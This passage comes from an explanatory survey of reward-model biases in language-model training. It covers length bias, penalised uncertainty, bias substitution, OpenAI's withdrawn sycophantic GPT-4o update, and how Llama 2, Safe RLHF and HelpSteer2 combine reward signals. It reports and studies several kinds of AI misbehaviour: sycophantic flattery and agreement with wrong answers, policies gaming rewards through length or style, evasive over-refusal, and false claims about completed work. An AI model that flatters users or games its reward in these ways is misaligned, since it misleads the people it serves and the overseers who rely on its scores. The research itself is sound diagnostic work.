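Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality (0.68), although this may be because better responses sound more assertive. Training may strengthen the link. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in other ways.

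### How much of the reward gain came from length

Overall ratings in the same study rose with response length until repetition became a problem. Reinforcement learning can exploit this preference. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from longer responses.

They trained policies with PPO on three preference datasets, starting from 7-billion-parameter Llama models. WebGPT has human judgements of answers to general questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical answers. RLCD has synthetic pairs, in which a language model received prompts designed to produce a better and a worse reply. The researchers sorted responses from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared the average reward within each bin. They then calculated

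share not due to length = (average reward gain within bins) / (total reward gain)

If a policy learned only to write longer responses, its responses of a given length would score the same as before, and the share would be zero.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
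| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2.0% for WebGPT is probably too low, because responses grew so much that few length bins contained many from both before and after training. When the researchers tripled the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which kept responses shorter, the share rose to 15.1%, but length still accounted for most of the gain. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had less to gain by writing more.

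The last row of the table comes from an experiment that replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

With the WebGPT target length of 156 tokens, a response of exactly that length scores 1 and one of 78 tokens scores 0.5, regardless of content. Policies trained on this length-only reward beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models used in place of human annotators, and they may also favour longer responses.

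But that can't be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses from the starting WebGPT model and kept the longest, the chosen responses averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. The policy trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. They suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive answers. Because length is partly a sign of quality, it is hard to remove its effect on a reward without also removing some of the credit for quality.

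The researchers traced most of the problem to the reward models, whose scores correlated with response length at 0.55 to 0.72. They tried balancing the preference data so that longer responses didn't win more often. On WebGPT the correlation disappeared, but accuracy at predicting human preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation remained at 0.62. Augmenting the training data worked better, cutting the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 without lowering accuracy. Subtracting a length penalty during reinforcement learning stopped the reward from improving on two of the three datasets.

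### What happens to an omitted criterion

An overall label that gives little weight to accuracy comes close to a reward that leaves accuracy out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove what optimisation does to an omitted criterion under these assumptions:

- People value several attributes of the world, and their overall utility rises whenever any one of them rises.
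- The attributes compete for limited resources. Each has a cost, and only combinations within a total budget are possible.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The reward rises with every attribute it includes, but it omits at least one.
- Optimisation continues until the reward is as high as it can go.

Their first theorem states that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free part of the budget for an attribute in the reward. The reward would then rise, so the earlier state could not have been final.

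As an example, take two criteria, helpfulness h and accuracy a, neither of which can go below zero. The budget is h² + a² ≤ 100, and people value the sum h + a. The policy starts at h = 6 and a = 8, and the reward counts only helpfulness. As the policy moves along the limit of the budget, it passes through these states:

| Helpfulness (the reward) | Accuracy | Overall value |
|---|---|---|
| 6.00 | 8.00 | 14.00 |
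| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8.00 | 6.00 | 14.00 |
| 9.00 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

The reward rises at every step, but the overall value rises slightly and then falls, so a developer who checked only early in training would conclude that the reward worked. Giving accuracy a small weight helps only a little. With a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on accuracy, the policy ends at h = 9.94 and a = 1.10, with an overall value of 11.04. This case is closer to what Hosking and colleagues found, since their annotators gave factual errors some weight.

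Losing the omitted criterion does not always reduce overall value. If people valued helpfulness five times as much as accuracy, the overall value in the example would rise from 38 to 50 even as accuracy vanished. A second theorem gives conditions under which optimisation must eventually do harm. Roughly, moving too far in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough for the loss to outweigh the gains. Diminishing returns make this likely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content recommendation system that has four valued attributes, including advertising revenue and community well-being. Whichever two they put in the reward, the overall value eventually fell below its starting point.

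Language models fit these assumptions only loosely. A policy that has not reached the limit of its abilities can become both more helpful and more accurate, and developers stop training long before the reward reaches its maximum. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits the damage. The theorem is therefore better evidence that training pushes an omitted criterion down than of how far that criterion will fall.

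One remedy in the paper is to hold the omitted attributes constant, which is difficult when nobody has listed them. Another is to update the reward during training to include whichever attributes currently add the most utility for the resources they use. In the example, this ratio is 1/(2h) for helpfulness and 1/(2a) for accuracy, or 0.083 and 0.063 at the start, so rewarding helpfulness is right at first. The ratios are equal when both criteria reach 7.07, and the developer should then stop training or change the reward. This method requires people to notice that accuracy is falling, and the experiment with assertive responses gives reason to doubt that they will.

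### Biases in newer reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now curate their preference data to prevent it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this and other biases persist in five reward models. Four are recent models that score near the top of public benchmarks, and the fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model from before the chatbot era.

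To test for length bias, the researchers used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be longer without being less correct. Each problem had a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer about as long as the concise one. The verbose answers averaged 477 words and the concise ones 171. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually preferred it when it was verbose. Several newer models more often chose a wrong answer over a verbose correct one, apparently because efforts to remove the bias towards length had gone too far.

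The newer models still penalised uncertainty. When the researchers added a phrase admitting doubt to the correct answer, the models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it expressed doubt. The crowdworkers similarly preferred assertive responses, although the study does not establish that human labels caused the models' preference.

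Another test measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. This fault led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o. The test used only questions that the reward model could answer correctly on its own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured agreeing with it between 24% and 63% of the time. The DeBERTa model had the highest rate, but a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI reached 58%. That model also favoured agreement 99.6% of the time when the user was right, so a policy trained against it would gain a lot of reward by agreeing in general.

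To test for a bias towards particular writing styles, the researchers took ten language models and calculated how typical each response was of each model compared with the other nine. The correlation between this typicality and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. A policy might therefore gain reward by imitating the style of some of these models.

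The proposed remedy works on the reward model's internal activations, the list of numbers from which it computes the score. The researchers average the activations for many verbose answers and for many concise ones, and take the difference as the direction that represents verbosity. If p is this direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation for a new response, the corrected activation is

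h − (p · h) p

This removes only the part of h that lies along p. The reward model then computes its score as usual, without retraining.

The correction reduced biases related to length, uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. It had little effect on general accuracy. The average score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and stayed at 70.1% with the uncertainty correction. It did not work for sycophancy, because removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Fein and colleagues think writing style is too closely tied to content for one direction to capture it.

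### Moving a bias instead of removing it

Most of these corrections target one bias at a time. In a later paper, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that the policy may respond by exploiting another bias that the correction left in place. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using one of the recent reward models from the earlier study, and subtracted a penalty for length:

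reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

They ran the training four times at each value of λ (0, 4 and 8). At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens from a response adds 2.7 points to its reward.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

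The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was correct. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same, so a developer relying on that test would have missed the problem.

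Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that expressing doubt takes extra words and reward models already penalise it, so a length penalty trains the policy more strongly to leave it out. This fits the rise in confidence but less clearly explains the much larger loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may also leave less room for working through a question, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

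They classify the results of correcting a bias by what happens to the true quality of the trained policy's responses and to its other biases:

| True quality | Other biases stay the same | Another bias shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of responses. The paper proves that no score calculated from such a set can reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the true quality of every response is known. The proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data, but a different policy at the start of training. After training, the four cases result in a successful correction, a contaminated success, a substitution and an overcorrection. This is possible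 because the correction cancels the link between length and reward in the test responses, but the trained policy writes different responses, where the link may not be the same.

In 2025, Zeyu Huang and other researchers published a correction for length bias that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to the five reward models on a set of general prompts, the average correlation between reward and length across all responses pooled together fell from 0.316 to 0.037. This pooled figure can mislead because best-of-n selection compares responses to the same prompt. In that comparison, the four recent models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the original one.

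The linear correction from the earlier paper did better in the same re-evaluation, improving true quality with four of the five reward models. The two papers share several authors, so an independent test would be useful. The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. The question of substitution also applies to ArmoRM's correction for verbosity.

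As a remedy, the paper proposes testing the corrected reward by using it. The developer would run best-of-n selection or a short period of training from at least two different starting models, then measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the responses. The paper proves that such evidence can distinguish the outcomes, provided the developer can measure true quality and has listed all the biases that matter. The second condition is harder to meet, because a policy can still shift towards a bias that nobody thought to measure.

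## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. In two posts, OpenAI explained the mistake and described how it combines reward signals and decides whether a new model is ready.

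The first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, appeared on 29 April and described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and added that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Under this broader description, a reply that encourages a rash decision can be sycophantic even if it contains no false statement. Fein and colleagues tested open reward models for a narrower behaviour, agreeing with a user's wrong answer.

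### Four days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained of unearned praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

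OpenAI withdrew a version known internally as HH and restored GG, which dated from late March. The names come from Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation for the *New York Times*, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. But GG was also one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going further back would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

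### How a new signal could weaken an old one

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the trained model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI often tests such changes separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. These ratings are informative because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

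OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not explain what this signal measures. OpenAI also saw that memory made sycophancy worse in some conversations, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

An example with invented figures shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.4 higher. If the thumbs signal gets 20% of the weight and the primary signal keeps 80%, the candid reply still leads:

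0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = +0.08

Now suppose that another team proposes a different signal with the same preference for flattery, also at 20%. Tested alone, it gives the same result of +0.08. With both additions, the primary signal keeps only 60% of the weight:

0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.04

Training would now favour the flattering reply, although the primary signal scores both replies as before. The second signal is only an illustration. OpenAI named one new signal, and memory or fresher data may have changed the outcome in some other way.

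Neither post mentions a reward signal specifically for sycophancy. If there was none, the primary signal limited flattery only as a side effect, and engineers could weaken that limit without meaning to.

### Why the checks before release missed it

OpenAI had four main kinds of checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
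| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions from talking to the model | Some said it felt slightly off |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI narrowed many candidates to the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. One candidate, HH, stood out in the A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Four employees told them that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back daily.

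The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because one of its measures was thumbs feedback, which the update had also added to the reward. A policy trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether it has become more useful or more flattering. OpenAI conceded that the test lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

According to OpenAI, hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. In either case, OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

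OpenAI did not test for sycophancy in its release process, although its Model Spec already discouraged it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process. Methods for testing sycophancy already existed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early work by Perez and colleagues, who generated tests automatically and found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Anthropic had an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The lack of testing therefore seems to have come from OpenAI's release process, which the company admitted was less formal for general behaviour than for the safety risks it already tracked.

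### How well the incident fits a masked regression

The April update broadly fits the definition of a masked regression, because the model became less candid while the user approval measures OpenAI relied on looked good.

However, this case may not fully fit the definition, which suggests that a real gain on one criterion hides a loss on another, as when better helpfulness hides worse honesty. In OpenAI's account, the flattery itself probably earned some of the approval. To that extent, the flattery raised the score without any separate improvement to weigh against it.

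OpenAI also considered many evaluations rather than a single number when deciding on the release, but none of them scored sycophancy. In this respect the case is closer to the omitted criterion that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed, because keeping scores separate helps only with criteria that somebody has thought to score.

The evidence about the cause is limited. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes "may have" contributed. It did not publish the reward signals, their weights or the scores on each signal before and after the update. It also did not describe retraining the model without the new thumbs signal, which would have been the most direct test. Outsiders cannot tell whether the total reward rose, or how much of the sycophancy came from that signal.

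Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI examined how HH was made and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This supports OpenAI's public account, but it also comes from inside OpenAI. GG's sycophancy is harder to explain, because a signal first added in April cannot have caused a fault in a March version. OpenAI's first post describes thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of teaching models to apply the Model Spec, so earlier use of these ratings may have contributed, though OpenAI did not say so.

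### Sycophancy as a separate score

In its first post, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, change its training and system prompts, and let more users test models before release. In its second, it promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the evidence was only qualitative. Such a rule prevents high scores on other criteria from making up for the problem, as they could in a weighted sum.

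Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave sycophancy its own results. (A system card is a developer's report on the safety testing of a model.) OpenAI graded responses to conversations resembling real use for their level of sycophancy and used the grade as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Sycophancy score |
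|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main, its successor | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model | 0.040 |

In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common from gpt-5-main than from GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI called these figures preliminary. Both comparisons used the GPT-4o of summer 2025 as the baseline, so they do not measure how sycophantic the withdrawn version was.

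OpenAI also reports the sycophancy results without the grading criteria or the weight of the new signal. If it used a similar grader to train and test the models, part of the improvement may be specific to what that grader recognises as sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that subtler sycophancy is better than the blatant kind in the short term, but warns that training against the visible behaviour may teach a model to flatter people without their noticing.

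Separate scores in the same card showed other regressions. On difficult prompts, gpt-5-main was significantly worse than GPT-4o at avoiding threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, but better at handling requests for help with illegal activities. An average over all categories could have hidden the regressions. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that the sexual content was of low severity and promising further work on the two categories that had worsened.

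Reducing sycophancy seems to have made ChatGPT less appealing to some users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 colder, and that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A sycophancy score can help the company see what it would give up to reach such a goal, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give the score.

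Later reports put more emphasis on related problems. In October 2025, OpenAI added new evaluations for sensitive conversations, developed as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes simulated conversations that test for emotional reliance, but gives no sycophancy score in its sections on safety, health, hallucinations and bias. The text on safety, health and alignment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers emotional reliance and deception, such as false claims about completed coding work, but does not describe a sycophancy test. These measures overlap with sycophancy but cannot replace a test for it, because a chatbot can praise a bad business plan without making anyone dependent on it or lying about its own work.

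OpenAI may still track sycophancy internally, and it has developed a more general check for unwanted behaviour before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which takes real conversations with an existing model, removes the model's last reply and has the new model write another. Graders then estimate how often known faults occur, while an automated audit looks for new ones. The method correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 types of fault whose frequency changed by at least half between releases.

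This could help with the weakness of the April tests, because the prompts come from ordinary use and the measurement does not depend on whether users liked the reply. But the graders and the audit still have to detect the fault. The estimates can also be far off. For one type of reward hacking, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the released model produced 35.2.

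### What outsiders have measured

Outside researchers have tested other versions and later models, but none appear to have measured HH, which was available for only a few days.

Anthropic, a competitor, tested OpenAI's models as they stood in early summer 2025, using an automated agent to hold thousands of long simulated conversations. It was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3. The tests came after the rollback, so they suggest that removing HH did not solve the sycophancy problem, but they cannot show how much worse HH had been.

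*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.2 in which people discussed decisions with a model. The main measure was whether the model offered more considerations for the person's initial leaning than against it. Another language model also rated agreement and flattery. Both ratings indicated sycophancy on average across 30 tasks, but the averages combine GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so they don't give a separate result for GPT-4o.

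Studies of sycophancy measure different behaviours under one name. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes a benchmark for how quickly a model gives in to repeated pressure, another for excessive validation of users' desired self-image, and a study of advice about personal relationships. A model could improve on one of these and get worse on another, so a single sycophancy score can also hide a regression.

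A model with a low sycophancy score may also be less likely to revise its answers when it receives well-supported information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that deference to users and this kind of revision tended to rise and fall together, both across models and when the researchers used simple methods to discourage sycophancy. The paper therefore recommends testing whether a model still changes its answers for good reasons whenever a developer reports that it has become less sycophantic.

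## Separate scores joined by a fixed rule: Llama 2 and HelpSteer2

Unlike OpenAI, two earlier projects published their rules for combining reward signals. For Llama 2, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, then used a threshold to choose between the two scores. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA had people rate each response on five criteria, trained a reward model to predict the ratings, and combined the predictions using fixed weights.

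### Two reward models for Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained a family of open chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers cite Anthropic's finding that helpfulness and safety can conflict. They argue that a single reward model would have to both pick the better response and tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones, and that training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety makes the task easier.

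Meta collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety, each with its own guidelines. For the safety comparisons, annotators also marked whether each response was safe. Meta left out of the safety data every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

The helpfulness model was also trained on safety comparisons, and about 10% of the safety model's training data concerned helpfulness. Meta then tested both models on both kinds of comparison. The table also gives the results for pairs in which annotators called one response "significantly better".

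| Test data | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness, clearest preferences | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| Safety, all pairs | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Safety, clearest preferences | 89.9% | 94.3% |

Each model did best on its own criterion, but the helpfulness model scored only 1.7 points below the safety model on safety. Anthropic's single-criterion models scored far below chance on the other criterion. The mixed training data used for Llama 2's models probably explains part of the difference. The safety comparisons may also have depended partly on ordinary quality, because both responses were safe in 47% of the pairs and both were unsafe in 35%. The figures support using the safety model for safety, but they don't show how much worse a single model trained on all the data would have been.

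### A threshold that switches between scores

For reinforcement learning with PPO, Meta combined the two scores, each between 0 and 1, by this rule:

- If the prompt has a tag marking it as likely to elicit unsafe responses, the reward is the safety score.
- If the safety score is below 0.15, the reward is the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

Consider an untagged prompt that asks how to get rid of a wasp nest. With invented scores, the rule treats a safe response and an unsafe one as follows:

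| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call pest control, or spray at dusk from a distance | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Pour petrol on the nest and light it | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

The second response has the higher helpfulness score, but helpfulness does not count when the safety score is below 0.15, so it cannot make up for the low safety score.

Before training, Meta converted each reward R to log(R / (1 − R)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1, and then rescaled the results to a common average and spread. The conversion gives 0.85 for the safe response and −2.44 for the unsafe one, and the rescaling does not change their order.

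The reward changes abruptly at the threshold. A response with a helpfulness score of 0.80 gets a reward of 0.80 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. The rule also compares scores from two different models as if they were on the same scale. A harmless but useless reply with a helpfulness score of 0.05 would get a lower reward than the advice about petrol.

On a tagged prompt, helpfulness has no effect, so a refusal with a safety score of 0.95 would beat a careful, useful answer scoring 0.90 on safety. The same incentive made Anthropic's early policies evasive.

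On Meta's safety test data, 89% of the responses with a safety score below 0.15 were unsafe, but this threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. On an untagged prompt, the rest would have received their helpfulness score. A higher threshold would probably catch more of them but also penalise more safe responses.

Because the rule is explicit, a developer can log both scores and see which one determined a given reward. Meta also tracked helpfulness and safety separately across successive versions of the model. But the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems, which the researchers noticed by reading its output, since neither score was designed to measure rhyme. They attributed this to training on samples from the previous version alone, and fixed it by including the best samples from all earlier versions.

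### A limit on harm with an adjustable weight

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, also kept two scores but replaced the switch with a limit. Their reward model scores helpfulness, and a separate cost model scores harm. Training maximises the average reward while trying to keep the average cost below a set level. (This is the kind of goal that Bowling and colleagues used to show that a scalar reward cannot express everything.)

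Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as violence and financial crime, and marked it safe or unsafe. They then ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% in other annotations that recorded a single overall preference.

The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings through a Bradley-Terry loss. An extra term in the loss uses the safe and unsafe labels to push the cost of harmful responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. Without this term, the scores would have no meaningful zero, so the developer would have no reference point for setting a limit.

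The training signal for a response is

(reward − λ · cost) / (1 + λ)

where λ, the multiplier, sets the weight on harm. It changes during training according to

new λ = λ · exp( α · λ · (average cost − limit) )

where α controls the speed of adjustment. In the third round of training, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and the limit was −3. Suppose the average cost is −1, which exceeds the limit by 2. The first update multiplies λ by exp(0.08) and raises it to 1.08. If the average cost stays at −1, the next update raises λ to 1.18, and the share of the weight on harm has then grown from 50% to 54%. If the average cost drops to −5, the following update lowers λ to about 1.07. The weight on harm therefore keeps rising for as long as the policy exceeds the limit, and falls once the policy is safely within it.

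Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. By the annotators' labels, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human evaluations, the model's Elo rating, which summarises head-to-head comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means the final model would win about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the starting model. Some of the improvement came from new adversarial prompts that the researchers added before the second and third rounds.

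To test the effect of changing the weight during training, they also trained policies on reward − ν · cost with seven fixed values of ν between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values improved one criterion at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better, but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier when GPT-4 judged the responses. A better fixed weight may exist, since the researchers tried nothing between 2 and 5. If λ settles at one value, the end of training uses an ordinary weighted sum, so much of the benefit may come from finding a good weight automatically.

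Safe RLHF still requires someone to choose the cost limit, which the researchers set at 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. The limit applies only to the average cost. If half of the responses had a cost of −10 and half had a cost of +2, the average would be −4, which meets the limit even though half of the responses are harmful. The researchers originally wanted every response to meet the limit, but considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. Later methods have tried to strengthen the guarantee. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one replaces the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs.

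### Five ratings for every response

NVIDIA's approach starts from ratings instead of comparisons. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A higher rating is better for the first three. For the last two, it only means that the response is more complex or wordier.

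At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best, then dropped about 10% of the samples because those ratings differed too much. Over the whole project, they and their contractor excluded about half the annotations. This filtering makes the data more consistent but also removes many responses that people really disagree about.

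The table shows the agreement between annotators in the final data (1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce) and each criterion's correlation with helpfulness. The last column shows the weights the researchers later used to combine the scores.

| Criterion | Agreement | Correlation with helpfulness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
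| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0 |

Helpfulness and correctness are almost the same measurement in HelpSteer2, so the two scores rarely give a developer separate information. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy matters more to helpfulness when nearly every response is coherent. Annotators may also have formed a general impression that influenced both ratings, as Hosking and colleagues suspected in their own study.

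The reward model is a language model with a final layer that outputs five numbers. Training uses regression to reduce the squared difference between each prediction and the average human rating. If a response's average rating for correctness is 4, a prediction of 3 adds 1 to the loss and a prediction of 2 adds 4.

Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, a predicted rating can be interpreted on its own. A helpfulness score of 4 is better than a 2 even when the responses answer different prompts, so a developer can discard every response below a fixed level. Wang and colleagues also argue that predicting verbosity separately helps the model avoid mistaking length for quality. That is plausible, but the data may help more, because the correlation between response length and helpfulness in it was only 0.08.

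On RewardBench, a model based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2, but only 73.9% after training on Anthropic's much larger HH-RLHF dataset. Nemotron-4 340B Reward, which NVIDIA built on its own larger language model, scored 92.0% and led the public ranking in June 2024.

### How one weight reverses a ranking

To train policies with the 70-billion-parameter reward model, the researchers combined its scores as

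total = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.80 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Suppose response A is accurate but brief, and response B is fuller but contains a small mistake:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 4 |
| Correctness | 4 | 3 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Verbosity | 1 | 3 |
| Total with the published weights | 6.95 | 6.80 |
| Total with correctness at 0.60 | 6.15 | 6.20 |

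With the published weights, including 0.80 for correctness and 0.65 for helpfulness, A scores higher than B. If the weight on correctness drops below 0.65, for example to 0.60, B scores higher.

A developer who dislikes long answers could also give verbosity a negative weight. With correctness weighted at 0.60, a verbosity weight of −0.1 lowers A's score by 0.1 to 6.05 and B's by 0.3 to 5.90, so A again scores higher.

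Anyone who disagrees with the ranking can identify the score or weight behind it. In Anthropic's merged data, the weights depended on the mix of comparisons and were never stated. But explicit weights alone don't show how much each criterion matters in practice, because ratings vary more on some criteria than on others. The standard deviation is 1.27 for correctness and 0.65 for coherence. After weighting, a difference of one standard deviation changes the total by about 1.02 for correctness and 0.29 for coherence.

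NVIDIA's researchers chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench prompts. The weights therefore reflect what predicts the benchmark's labels, not a decision about how much correctness should count. Choosing them this way also makes RewardBench a less independent test of the combined score.

Despite the large weight on correctness, accuracy on TruthfulQA, the multiple-choice test the researchers used to measure correctness, fell from 60.3% to 56.3% after PPO training on the combined score. They suspect the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions. Repeated rounds of DPO, with pairs chosen by the same formula, reached 63.3%, so the weights were probably not the cause. A developer who watched only the reward model's correctness score could have missed the drop, so a separate test is useful even when the reward includes correctness.

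### Prompts that the weights do not suit

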